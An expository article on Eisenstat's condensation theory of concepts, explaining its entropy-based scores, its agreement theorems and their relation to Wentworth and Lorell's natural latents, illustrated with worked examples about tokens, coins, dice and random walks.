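# Condensation: Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts and its relation to natural latents

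## What is condensation, and how does it score a set of concepts?

Condensation is a mathematical theory of how descriptions of the world are organised into concepts. Sam Eisenstat introduced it in *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025). Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), brought it to a wider readership on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) surveys the theory's open problems.

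Condensation addresses an old question about when different minds will arrive at the same concepts. A cook and a botanist sort the same garden differently, and neither seems to be making a mistake. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes the problem using generative models, which can produce data like the data a mind has seen. If concepts are the chunks from which such a model is built, the choice of chunks often looks arbitrary, since it depends on the hypotheses a mind started with and on details of its construction. Yet some concepts look less arbitrary than others, and one would expect quite different minds to arrive at them.

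Eisenstat defines a score for any way of dividing a description into concepts. He also proves an objectivity theorem, which says roughly that two descriptions with good enough scores must contain matching concepts. In related work, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) address much the same question in *Natural Latents*, where they look for conditions under which one agent's explanatory variables are guaranteed to be a function of another's.

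### Bits, entropy and dependence

The score counts bits, as defined in Claude Shannon's information theory. An outcome of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, as though it were one of 1/p equally likely possibilities. The entropy of a random variable X, written H(X), is the expected number of bits its outcome carries. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, while a flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict. The joint entropy H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair, so two independent fair coin flips have a joint entropy of 2 bits.

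Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average number of bits needed to specify X for someone who already knows Y. If X is the result of a fair coin flip and Y is a photograph of the coin after it landed, H(X | Y) is 0 bits. If Y is instead the result of a separate flip, H(X | Y) is 1 bit. Mutual information is H(X) minus H(X | Y), so X shares 1 bit with the photograph and none with the separate flip.

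Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them gives you no further information about the other. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. You draw a coin without looking and flip it twice. Heads on the first flip raises the chance of heads on the second from 50% to 82%, because the coin is now more likely to be the first kind. If you already knew which kind it was, the first flip would teach you nothing about the second. The flips depend on each other only through the kind of coin, and a theory of concepts ought to single out a variable like "which kind of coin" as worth having.

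### Compression and condensation

Shannon proved that no code can have an average length below the entropy of what it encodes. Modern methods such as arithmetic coding come very close to that limit, so entropy can stand in for length in what follows. Demski gives the example of a woman who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. If most of the visitors are starlings, she can write down the species only when the bird is not a starling. This makes her diary shorter because the code fits her expectations.

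That aim doesn't guarantee a readable diary. Suppose it records each day's weather as sunny, cloudy or rainy. If half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, the code 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain has the shortest possible average length, and each day has its own codeword. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, the entropy is about 1.58 bits a day, but the best code that treats each day separately averages 1.67. A shorter code has to encode several days together. Five days have 243 possible records, which fit into 8 bits, or 1.6 bits a day, but then no bit belongs to any particular day, and a reader who wants only Wednesday generally has to decode the whole block.

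The same goes for algorithmic information theory, which measures a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Demski points out that length is the only criterion, so an incomprehensible program beats an elegant one that is one bit longer. The shortest program may still be something like an elegant scientific theory of the data, as people who like this measure tend to imagine.

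Condensation instead minimises how much of the record a reader must retrieve to answer questions about it. Demski explains the idea with an information desk that must be able to answer a fixed list of questions. The clerks cannot memorise the answers, so they rely on a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A guest asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The score is the total amount of text in the notebooks fetched. It doesn't count shelf space or the clerk's mental effort in working out the answers from the notebooks.

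Suppose some guests ask about fluid mechanics and others about population dynamics, which both use differential equations. The desk could print the material on differential equations in both notebooks, and a guest who asked about one subject would be no worse off. But for a guest who asked about both, the clerk would carry the same material twice. Moving it to a third notebook, tagged with both subjects, removes the duplicate without adding to what the clerk carries for a single question. If a notebook has every tag, the clerk always fetches it, so it can hold the instructions for reading all the others. The desk therefore benefits from building up a library of shared ideas, but only because some guests ask more than one thing.

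The tags also penalize lumping, because if the desk merged everything into one dense volume, every guest would have to wait for the whole of it. This pressure favours a property that Demski later named local relevance, which means that a small part of the record is enough to answer a typical question. For example, you can tell whether a number is negative by checking for a minus sign at the front, and you can work out a person's age from the date of birth on an identity card. You can't look up the quality of a painting in one place, since it is spread over the whole canvas. Demski connects local relevance with what people mean when they call a representation symbolic.

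### The formal setup

Eisenstat's paper replaces the notebooks with random variables and the amount of text with entropy. It starts with a list of observables, X_1 to X_n, which the description must account for. Demski suggests reading each one as the answer to a question of interest. Eisenstat calls them "given variables" and avoids the word "observable", partly because nobody has to observe them directly (they may be things one has already come to believe in) and partly because dividing experience into variables is already a conceptual choice. The theory takes that division as given. For a set A of observables, X_A means all the observables in A together, and H(X_A) is their joint entropy.

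A latent variable is one that somebody posits to organise or explain the observables, as a doctor posits an infection to explain a fever and a cough. In condensation each latent has a scope, the set of observables that it helps to determine, and Y_S is the latent with scope S. The scope, which Eisenstat calls the "contribution", serves as the tags. There is one slot for every non-empty set of observables, so three observables give seven slots and ten give 1,023. Gillen and Chiang note that most slots normally hold a constant, which has no entropy and takes no bits to read. They also note that two latents with the same scope count as one. A single Y_S may therefore contain several things that a person would list as separate concepts.

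The latent that bears on every observable is the "top" latent, and those that bear on only one observable each are the "bottom" latents. For repeated flips of a coin from the bag, the top latent is the kind of coin, and the bottom latents hold whatever is specific to each flip. The kind of coin is not a function of the flips, since a run of heads can come from either kind. Eisenstat allows this by letting the latents occupy a larger probability space than the observables, so a new concept need not be definable in terms of the old ones.

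A family of latents is a latent variable model if each observable X_i can be rebuilt exactly from the latents whose scope contains i, or in symbols, H(X_i | all Y_S with i in S) = 0. Without this requirement, latents that contained no information would get the best score.

There are two scores, and each assigns a cost to every set A of observables that someone might ask about. The simple score adds up the entropies of the latents that the clerk would fetch:

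simple score of A = the sum of H(Y_S) over all scopes S that meet A

Here S "meets" A if the two sets have at least one observable in common. The conditioned score runs over the same latents but charges less for each of them:

conditioned score of A = the sum of H(Y_S | all Y_T with T strictly larger than S) over all scopes S that meet A

"Strictly larger" means that T contains everything in S and something more. Conditioning on these larger sets is legitimate because if S has an observable in common with A, then so does every T that contains S, so the clerk who fetches Y_S also has Y_T. The narrower notebook can therefore leave out what is in the wider one, as a text on fluid mechanics leaves out the basics of differential equations. The simple score counts the full entropy of each notebook, as if it had to make sense alone. Conditioning never raises entropy, so the conditioned score is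 never higher than the simple score.

The conditioned score also cannot fall below H(X_A). Suppose we order the fetched latents so that wider scopes come before narrower ones. Their joint entropy is the sum of each latent's entropy given all the latents before it. The score conditions each latent only on those whose scopes strictly contain its own, all of which come earlier in the order. Conditioning on fewer variables cannot lower entropy, so the score is at least the joint entropy. The joint entropy is in turn at least H(X_A), because the fetched latents are enough to rebuild X_A.

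The score gap, which is the conditioned score minus H(X_A), can therefore arise at either step. It arises at the first if the fetched latents repeat information in ways that the nesting of scopes does not account for, and at the second if they contain information not needed for the answer. A model whose gap is zero for every set A is a perfect condensation.

### Three tokens

A small example shows both kinds of waste. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three tokens (here, words) follow, each chosen independently and with equal probability from two words on that topic: cat or dog for animals, hammer or saw for tools. One draw might be "cat, dog, cat" and another "hammer, saw, hammer". The observables X_1, X_2 and X_3 are the three tokens.

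The total entropy is 4 bits, one for the topic and one for the word choice at each of the three positions. A single token has an entropy of 2 bits because it reveals both the topic and its own word choice. Two tokens have a joint entropy of 3 bits, not 4, because they share a topic.

The simplest arrangement stores each raw token at its own scope, so Y_{1}, Y_{2} and Y_{3} are 2-bit copies of the tokens and every other slot is constant. To answer a question about tokens 1 and 2, the reader then reads 4 bits, although the two tokens have a joint entropy of 3 bits, because both copies contain the topic. For all three tokens, the reader reads 6 bits, although the joint entropy is 4 bits.

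The second arrangement stores the topic at scope {1,2,3} and only the choice between the two words at each single position. Someone who asks about tokens 1 and 2 now reads the topic and two word choices, which total 3 bits. Someone who asks about all three tokens reads 4 bits, and someone who asks about one reads 2. Each total equals the entropy of the tokens asked about.

If the topic is moved to scope {2,3}, token 1 can no longer draw on it, so the rebuilding rule forces all of token 1, including the topic, into Y_{1}. A question about tokens 1 and 2 then takes 4 bits: 2 from Y_{1}, 1 for the topic and 1 for the second word choice. A question about all three tokens takes 5. The conditioned score still counts the topic twice, because {2,3} does not contain {1}. The extra bit appears on exactly the questions that reach both copies of the topic, so a question about tokens 2 and 3 still takes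 only 3 bits.

A fourth arrangement packs all 4 bits into a single latent with scope {1,2,3}, as a compressor would. This is perfect for a reader who wants everything, but every other reader must also fetch all 4 bits, including one who asked about a single token and needed only 2. The waste here comes from fetching irrelevant bits rather than from repetition.

| Question about | Entropy | Raw tokens | Topic at {1,2,3} | Topic at {2,3} | One packed latent |
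|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one token | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| tokens 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| tokens 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| tokens 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| all three tokens | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement matches the entropy in every row, so it would be the best choice however often guests asked each question. This is why Demski can say that, in the best case, the probabilities of the questions drop out of the theory.

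In these four arrangements the simple and conditioned scores are equal, because no latent shares information with one of wider scope. The scores differ if the librarian files the topic at {1,2,3} but also leaves the full raw tokens at the single positions. The simple score for one token is then 1 + 2 = 3 bits. The conditioned score counts only the 1 bit of the raw token that the topic doesn't determine, so it is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. This is the same conditioned score as when the single positions hold only that remaining bit. That seems right, since the two arrangements contain the same ideas, filed in the same places, and differ only in how the narrow notebooks are written.

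### One notebook per question

A commenter under Demski's review objected that "perfect" was a misnomer, since one notebook per question would always be perfect. If that were true, the score would be useless as a guide to concepts, because the best-scoring library would contain no shared ideas.

The objection holds for guests who ask only one question. In the first row of the table, raw tokens take 2 bits, which equals the entropy, so no arrangement can use fewer. But with one notebook per question, a set A needs the sum of its members' separate entropies, which equals their joint entropy only if the observables in A are independent. For the tokens, the sum exceeds the joint entropy by 1 bit on any pair and by 2 bits on the full set. The reply in the same discussion was that the optimal arrangement typically isn't one notebook per question and tends to recover the latents a person would want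 to write down anyway.

The exchange does show that the scores depend heavily on the guests who ask several questions together. Without them, the table has only its first row, where the raw tokens, the well-filed topic and the misfiled topic all tie at 2 bits. It is fair to ask whether real minds face anything like this pattern of retrieval, and Demski himself finds the assumption hard to justify except by its results.

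The objection is somewhat stronger for the bag of coins. Let the observables be flips of one coin drawn from the bag. With one notebook per flip, answering a question about a single flip takes 1 bit, which equals its entropy. A shelf that files the kind of coin at the top uses 1 bit for that and 0.47 for the flip. It overshoots by 0.47 because one flip leaves the kind of coin uncertain, so the reader has fetched more than the answer required. For a question about two flips, the shelf with the top latent does better, overshooting by 0.26 bits while separate notebooks overshoot by 0.32. With more flips, the overshoot for separate notebooks keeps growing, eventually by about half a bit per flip, while the overshoot for the other shelf shrinks towards zero as the flips reveal the kind of coin. Gillen and Chiang find the same pattern in data that fall into clusters, where the gap measures how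 precisely the observations being asked about determine the cluster's parameters. No arrangement of the coin flips brings the gap to zero for every question, so which shelf is better here depends on how many flips people tend to ask about at once.

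## When must two good descriptions of the same data share their concepts?

One library for the three tokens had a score gap of zero on every question, but no library for the coin flips did. This is because you can tell the topic from a single word but can't be sure of the kind of coin from a single flip. Eisenstat's agreement results are strongest when a single observable reveals a latent, and they weaken as more observables are needed.

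### When a perfect score is possible

The score gap for a set A splits into two parts. The first is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another. If outcomes x occur with probabilities P(x), but somebody designs a code for the probabilities Q(x), the divergence is the average number of extra bits that this mistake costs:

D(P || Q) = the sum over all x of P(x) log2(P(x) / Q(x))

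The average number of extra bits is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. In the weather diary, the code designed for a place where half the days are sunny uses about 0.08 extra bits a day in a place where the three kinds of weather are equally common.

For the score gap, P is the true joint distribution of the latents that the clerk fetches for A. Q is the distribution they would have if each depended only on the latents of strictly larger scope. Then:

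score gap of A = D(P || Q) + H(fetched latents | X_A)

The divergence measures repeated information, and the other term measures information the reader didn't need. Copies of the raw tokens waste 1 bit on any pair, which is counted in the divergence. The single packed latent wastes 2 bits on any one token, which are counted in the other term.

Neither part can be negative, so the gap is zero only if both parts are zero. By Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10, a latent variable model is a perfect condensation exactly when each latent is a function of any single observable in its scope, and the latents depend on one another only through latents of larger scope. One observable must be enough because, when a guest asks only about X_i, the clerk fetches every latent whose scope contains i, and some of that is wasted unless X_i determines all of it.

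Some data cannot come close to passing this test. Suppose X_1 and X_2 are independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and X_3 is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two are independent and determine the third, so the joint entropy is 2 bits. In a perfect condensation, a latent with scope {1,2} would be a function of X_1 and also a function of X_2, so it would have to be constant because X_1 and X_2 are independent. The same holds for every other shared scope, so each observable needs its own 1-bit notebook, and a question about all three takes 3 bits, which is 1 more than the joint entropy.

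A librarian could instead file X_1 at scope {1,3} and X_2 at scope {2,3}, and let the clerk work out X_3. The question about all three then takes 2 bits, but so does the question about X_3 alone, even though X_3 has an entropy of only 1 bit. Any two of the three bits can serve as the basic ones, which gives three libraries with different concepts. Each uses 1 bit more than the entropy on a single question, and because the example is symmetric, there is no reason to prefer one library over the others.

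This is the sort of case behind Demski's remark in *Condensation* that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately, because interaction information can be negative. Interaction information is the mutual information of two variables minus their mutual information given a third. X_1 and X_2 have no mutual information on their own, but given X_3, each determines the other, so their interaction information is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. In a Venn diagram of the three entropies, this is the value of the region where all three overlap, and a notebook can't contain a negative amount of information.

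The biased coin fails less badly. When the kind of coin is placed at the top, the gap falls from 0.47 bits for one flip to about 0.003 bits for ten. Clusters of points do better than coins because one point already locates the centre of its cluster fairly well. Most everyday concepts are probably like the coin or the clusters, in that several observations together establish what no single observation can.

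### Agreement in the perfect case

Eisenstat proves in Theorem 5.15 that any two perfect condensations of the same observables hold the same information at and above every scope. Both condensations must describe the same list of observables with the same joint distribution, so the theorem does not cover two minds that divide up their experience differently.

For the proof, let Y and Z be the two models and let S be any scope. Let f be all the latents of Y whose scope contains S, including Y_S itself. By Theorem 5.10, f is a function of X_i for each i in S. By the rebuilding rule, X_i is a function of the latents of Z whose scope contains i. So if S is {1,2,3}, each of three groups of Z's latents determines f: those whose scope contains 1, those whose scope contains 2 and those whose scope contains 3.

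The remaining step is to show that the latents common to all three groups are enough. Let U be the group for observable 1, V the group for observable 2, and W the latents that belong to both. Each group is "upward closed", meaning it contains every latent above any of its members. Since Z's latents depend on one another only through latents of larger scope, any dependence between U and V must run through W, so they are independent given W.

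Yet U and V each determine f. If W did not determine f, someone who knew W and then learned U would find out f, and so learn something new about V. Independence rules that out, so f must be a function of W. The same step, applied to W and the group for observable 3, leaves only the latents of Z whose scope contains {1,2,3}. Swapping Y and Z gives the result in the other direction.

The theorem matches each latent together with those above it, but individual latents may not match at all. In the library for the three tokens, suppose one librarian records the word choice at position 1 as 0 for cat or hammer and 1 for dog or saw. Another uses 0 for cat or saw and 1 for dog or hammer. Both libraries are perfect condensations, but the two notebooks for position 1 share no information. A 0 in the first means the word is cat or hammer, which the second records as 0 and 1 respectively. Given the topic,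 however, each notebook determines the other. Kirchner (2026), in *elementary condensation*, calls this agreement "cumulative", since two representations can distribute the same information differently across the levels.

### Agreement with imperfect scores

The argument survives small errors, because its central step has an approximate version. For any f, and any groups U and V with common part W:

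H(f | W) ≤ H(f | U) + H(f | V) + I(U; V | W)

Here I(U; V | W) is the mutual information of U and V for someone who already knows W. If U and V each nearly determine f, and they are nearly independent given W, then W nearly determines f. To see this, suppose we know W and then learn U, which may reveal more about f. Any part of this new information that V also reveals counts as dependence between U and V, and any part that V does not reveal counts towards H(f | V). The uncertainty about f that remains after learning U counts towards H(f | U).

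The inequality also shows that every library for the XOR example has a gap of at least a seventh of a bit on some question. Suppose a library's gap is at most e bits on every question. Since X_1 and X_2 are independent, the latents that bear on both hold at most 2e bits in total, and the same is true for the other pairs. That much sharing can bring the question about all three observables from 3 bits down to 2 + e only if e is at least one seventh.

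Theorem 6.8, the objectivity theorem, generalises the repeated step in the proof from single observables to any collection of batches of observables. It gives an upper bound on the uncertainty in f given the latents of Z that bear on at least one observable in every batch. The bound is the sum of the uncertainties in f that remain after seeing each whole batch on its own, plus one mutual-information term for each merging of two groups.

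Suppose there are twenty flips of one coin from the bag, split into two batches of ten, and let f be the kind of coin. Each batch leaves about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about f. In any other library for the same twenty flips, the latents that bear on both batches must determine f to within about 0.005 bits, plus any dependence that remains between the two batches' latents given the ones they share. If the library's latents obey the ordering well, this remaining dependence is small, so the widely shared latents together nearly determine the kind of coin, even though no single flip reveals it.

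The conclusion is weaker than in the perfect case because a latent can be relevant to both batches without being relevant to all twenty flips. More batches narrow the list of latents that might hold the information, but each batch adds error to the bound.

### Almost perfect condensation

To remove a latent Z_T from that list, one chooses a batch that contains nothing in T, so that Z_T doesn't bear on it. This works well if there are few latents to remove, the batches still reveal f, and the latents have little unexplained dependence. Eisenstat builds these requirements into the definition of an almost perfect condensation. The number of latents must stay below a limit. Any set containing more than k of the observables in a latent's scope must determine that latent up to a small error. Any two upward-closed groups of latents must be nearly independent given the latents they have in common.

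If both models meet this standard, one can recover Y_S from a batch outside T whenever more than k members of S lie outside T. The only latents of Z that one cannot remove from the list are then those whose scope contains all but at most k members of S, which is an approximate version of "at and above S". But if Z has several latents with nearly the same scope, they all stay on the list. Eisenstat therefore adds a condition called well-separatedness, which requires that for any two latents, at least one scope has more than k observables that the other lacks. Scopes with only one observable are exempt.

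In his example, a player draws several biased dice from a bag and rolls them two at a time, writing down only the sum. The sums are the observables and the biases are the latents. The scope of each bias is the set of sums to which its die contributed. Each sum also has a bottom latent, which holds whatever the biases don't determine about it. If there are 20 dice and the player rolls every pair 100 times, there are 19,000 sums. Each die contributes to 1,900 of them, and any two dice have only 100 in common.

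We can learn little about either die from a single sum. But if the dice in the bag differ enough, we can identify one die's bias from a large part of its 1,900 sums, because they combine it with many different partners. Die 2 is absent from 1,800 of die 1's sums, so we can show that another good library holds the bias of die 1 in latents other than the one that corresponds to die 2. If the player had nearly always rolled these two dice together, there would be too few such sums to separate the two dice.

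How closely two libraries match then depends on which of them are well-separated:

| Two almost perfect condensations | What matches |
|---|---|
| both well-separated | latents pair off one to one, and each nearly determines its partner |
| only one well-separated | latents of the other fall into groups, one group for each latent of the well-separated model |
| neither well-separated | a small set of latents in each model nearly determines any given latent in the other |

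These results are less firmly established than Theorems 5.10, 5.15 and 6.8. According to Eisenstat, almost perfect condensation still had no good reference in mid-2026. His definitions of it varied somewhat, and he described the consequences in the table without formal statements or proofs. The version of the theory that uses strings instead of random variables has worked arguments for two particular arrangements of latents, but the general one-to-one matching may need another assumption, such as that every latent is necessary. Eisenstat also concedes that the dice are rather artificial and that the definition includes some arbitrary choices, such as using one error bound for several quantities.

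Small gaps in the scores imply most of this standard, even though its definition doesn't mention how much text a clerk fetches. If A contains even one observable from S, a clerk who answers a question about A fetches Y_S and everything above it, so the uncertainty about those latents given X_A is at most the gap. The KL part of the gap likewise limits the dependence between upward-closed groups. The only part of the standard that doesn't follow is its limit on the number of latents.

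The reverse needs a stronger assumption. Suppose that upward-closed groups are nearly independent given what they share, and that X_A nearly determines each latent fetched for A, together with the latents above it. If there are m fetched latents and no error exceeds e bits, the gap for A is less than 2me. But almost perfect condensation guarantees recovery of a latent only from more than k observables in its scope, so it does not ensure a low gap for questions about only a few observables. In the biased coin example, with thousands of flips and k set at ten, a library that files the kind of coin at the top is almost perfect, but a guest who asks about one flip still reads 0.47 bits too many.

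That makes almost perfect condensation the more useful standard for concepts that take several observations to recognise. Requiring low gaps on every question would exclude the coin's kind, which is a clear example of a worthwhile latent.

### Concepts at nearby scales

One-to-one matching can fail even when the latents obey the ordering exactly. Eisenstat's example is a random walk, in which a walker steps up or down with equal probability at each moment. The observables are the walker's positions at successive times. One way to organise them is to cut the period at some time near the middle and file the position at that time as the top latent. Given that position, the walk before the cut is independent of the walk after it. The librarian can then cut each part again, filing the position at each new cut with the scope of the part it divides, until only single moments remain.

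The walk has no natural places to cut. For a walk of 1,000 steps from a known start, one librarian might make the first cut at step 500 and another at step 480. The position at step 500 has an entropy of about 5.5 bits, which falls to about 3.2 bits once the position at step 480 is known. If the second librarian also has a cut at step 505, knowing both positions leaves about 2 bits. Further cuts close to step 500 reduce the uncertainty again. So each latent in one library is roughly a function of a few latents in the other, some of them from lower levels.

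The lack of a one-to-one match seems right here, since the choice between 480 and 500 is arbitrary. The libraries still agree on the coarse shape of the walk. Eisenstat asks whether few-to-one matching is the best possible, and whether the analysis extends to the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins in which each tends to align with its neighbours. Near the temperature at which large-scale order breaks down, the grid forms domains that contain smaller islands of similar shape, which contain even smaller ones. Physicists use a procedure called renormalization to describe such systems with coarse-grained variables. A suitable agreement theorem would show how the variables of two renormalization schemes relate.

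Scenes made of ordinary objects raise a related difficulty. In a picture of a tree, for example, the observables could be the colours of points. A latent with a wide scope gives the tree's rough position and shape, and a narrower one gives the details of a large branch. Someone who has seen no points near the branch may have a poor idea of the tree's shape, so k must be large enough that the points elsewhere on the tree don't count as sufficient. But showing that another library's tree latent doesn't depend on its branch latent requires recovering the tree from those same points, so k must be small. If the branch is tiny compared with the tree, a small k works, because the rest of the picture determines the tree's shape. For a medium-sized branch, no value of k meets both requirements.

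Counting points is also a crude measure of how much one has seen. One learns less about the tree's shape from a hundred points crowded into one corner than from a hundred scattered across it. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a looser relation, under which a set of points "almost contains" the tree if every part of the tree lies within a certain distance of some point in the set. Many of the same arguments work for any such relation, but the conclusion then depends on which one is chosen, and he has no general account of how to choose. He would like the choice to be approximately unique, for much the same reason that he wants the concepts to be.

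## How does condensation relate to natural latents?

Wentworth and Lorell prove an agreement theorem using much less mathematics than Eisenstat, because they consider one latent at a time. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observables but may explain those observables with different latents. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have quite different internal structures. Yet people do seem to share concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its likely meanings before they hear it.

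Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. A scientist might want the same guarantee for a concept, so that it carries over into theories nobody has thought of yet.

### Mediation and redundancy

Bob's latent can't be completely arbitrary, because the observables must be independent given either agent's latent. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. For example, the kind of coin drawn from the bag mediates between the coin's flips. Their other condition, redundancy, requires each observable to determine the latent on its own. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

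Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this elsewhere with two drawings. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy with only the green lines, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures. You can read them off either picture, and once you know them, seeing Alice's purple lines doesn't help you predict Bob's. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate natural latent. A moderately small chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

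Both conditions have approximate versions, with errors measured in bits. The redundancy error is the largest value of H(L | X_i) over the observables X_i, where L is the latent. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which the observables are independent given L. For two observables, this is the conditional mutual information I(X_1; X_2 | L).

### Why natural latents translate

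Suppose L mediates between X_1 and X_2, and another latent, L', is a function of each of them. Then L must determine L', by the same argument that Eisenstat uses for groups of latents. With observables in place of the groups, his inequality becomes:

H(L' | L) ≤ H(L' | X_1) + H(L' | X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 | L)

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before she starts, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she knows only the second batch of flips, she has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, mostly because the coin might be close to fair. If she knows the first batch, she has none. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the inequality shows that it determines the first result to within 0.058 bits. Their general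 theorem gives a looser bound of about 0.12 bits because it counts the larger redundancy error twice.

If Alice's latent is natural, she has her guarantee, because Bob's latent mediates and therefore determines hers. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X_1 itself as his latent, because X_1 and X_2 are independent given X_1. He could also use X_2, for the same reason. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of each observable on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

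Memorising one of two observables is an odd way to explain both, but the theorem lets Bob do it, which is partly why Alice needs such a demanding condition. Condensation constrains Bob more. If he filed all of X_1 at the top of his library, answering a question about X_2 alone would usually take too many bits.

### When one observable is not enough

Exact natural latents are rare because L must be a function of X_1 and also of X_2. The two observables must therefore obey a deterministic constraint, and they must also be independent given L. Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate natural latents in systems where some features last much longer than others. For example, if a fly is shut in one of two rooms, its position now and its position an hour later both reveal which room it is in, and probably share little other information. The random walk has no such gap between fast and slow changes,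 which helps explain why there was no natural time at which to cut it.

In other cases, a single observable gives too little information to recover the latent. One roll of a die hardly reveals its bias, but any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate. A weaker form of redundancy requires only that you can recover the latent from all the observables but one, whichever one you leave out. A latent that mediates is a weak natural latent if it meets this condition, and a strong one if you can recover it from any single observable. With only two observables, the two conditions are the same.

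The kind of coin is a weak natural latent over twenty flips, since any nineteen of them nearly determine it. It becomes a strong natural latent if you treat the flips as two batches of ten. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this sort of grouping because their error bounds grow with the number of observables.

Any mediator also determines a weak natural latent, at least in the exact case. Given the mediator, the observables are independent, so you can get from any possible combination of their values to any other by changing one observable at a time. None of these changes can alter the weak natural latent, because the other observables determine it. The latent is therefore constant once you know the mediator.

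Almost perfect condensation has a threshold k, which sets how many observables it takes to reveal a latent. Varying k gives a range of conditions between strong and weak redundancy. For a latent that bears on all n observables, k = 0 gives the strong form and k = n − 2 gives the weak form.

### From a condensation to natural latents

Gillen and Chiang proved the first detailed correspondences between the two theories in March 2026. They start with a latent variable model whose score gap is at most e bits on every question. For any set A of at least two observables, they bundle all the latents that bear on two or more members of A. This bundle is a weak natural latent over A, with errors of at most e.

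To show redundancy, suppose we leave one observable out of A. Every latent in the bundle still bears on at least one of the remaining observables, so a clerk answering a question about those observables fetches the whole bundle. The score gap limits how much uncertainty about the fetched latents is left once those observables are known, so the remaining observables determine the bundle to within e bits.

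For mediation, we look at the latents that the clerk fetches for A from outside the bundle. Each is relevant to only one observable in A, so we can sort them into piles, one for each observable. Given the bundle, each observable is a function of its own pile, so the observables can depend on one another only if the piles do. The conditioned score counts any such dependence as repeated information, so the mediation error is also at most e.

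The argument uses only the gaps for A and for A with one observable missing, so the kind of coin can be a good weak natural latent over twenty flips even though the library has a gap of 0.47 bits on a single flip.

To get a strong natural latent, Gillen and Chiang keep only the latents whose scope contains all of A. A clerk fetches all of these for a question about any single member of A, so each observable in A determines them to within e bits. But these latents may not mediate, because two members of A might share something that a third lacks. If they leave d bits of uncertainty about the rest of the bundle, the mediation error can exceed e by at most d for each observable in A. The construction therefore works well when A has almost no lower-level shared structure.

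### From a natural latent to a condensation

The construction in the other direction takes a strong natural latent L with errors of at most e. Gillen and Chiang file L at the scope that contains all the observables, file each raw X_i at its own scope, and leave the other slots constant. Anyone can rebuild the observables, since they are on the shelf. The conditioned score of A is:

H(L) + the sum of H(X_i | L) over all i in A

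Mediation implies that this is at most H(L, X_A) + e, and redundancy implies that H(L, X_A) is at most H(X_A) + e, so the gap is at most 2e.

This makes the agreement theorem for natural latents a special case of the one for condensations. Two exact natural latents over the same observables give two perfect condensations. By Theorem 5.15, these hold the same information at and above every scope. There is nothing above the full scope, so each natural latent determines the other.

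The one-sided guarantee, in which only Alice's latent is natural, follows from Theorem 6.8. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between two observables but contains much unnecessary detail. If he files it at the top and the raw observables below it, his library may score very badly. Theorem 6.8 still applies, because it requires only that his latents have little unexplained dependence and that each observable reveals Alice's latent. With one observable in each batch, the theorem gives the inequality above.

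### Two speakers and four words

The two theories give different answers when some information is shared by all the variables and some by only a few of them. Suppose two people each say two words. A fair coin flip G decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Another flip, P, decides whether the first speaker uses English or French, and Q does the same for the second speaker. Each word also has a private bit, which picks cat or dog (chat or chien in French) if the topic is animals, and hammer or saw (marteau or scie) if it is tools. A draw might be "chien, chat, dog, dog".

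Each word, or token, reveals 3 bits: the topic, its speaker's language and the private choice. No exact strong natural latent exists over all four tokens. The topic is the only information you can recover from each token, but tokens 1 and 2 aren't independent given the topic, because they also share a language.

Allowing a small error doesn't help. Tokens 1 and 2 each determine P, so a latent that nearly mediates between them must nearly determine P. But token 3 carries no information about P, so it can't nearly determine such a latent. For any latent, at least one of the two errors is half a bit or more.

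The bundle (G, P, Q) is an exact weak natural latent. Any three tokens determine the topic and both languages, and given these, only the private choices remain unknown. But the bundle has no preferred parts. Someone could equally well describe it as the topic, the first speaker's language and whether the two speakers use the same language.

Condensation does distinguish the parts. It places G at scope {1,2,3,4}, P at {1,2}, Q at {3,4} and each private bit at its own token, which is a perfect condensation. With the other description, a guest would need the first speaker's language to work out the second's, so asking about token 3 alone would mean reading 4 bits instead of 3.

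The same library contains natural latents over smaller sets of tokens:

| Tokens | Entropy and score | Weak natural latent | Bits in every scope's overlap | Shared bits left over | Strong natural latent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | G, P | G, P | 0 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | G | G | 0 | yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | G, P | G | 1 | no |
| all four | 7 | G, P, Q | G | 2 | no |

The fourth column lists the latents that bear on all the tokens in the row. If these latents make up the whole bundle, the bundle is a strong natural latent.

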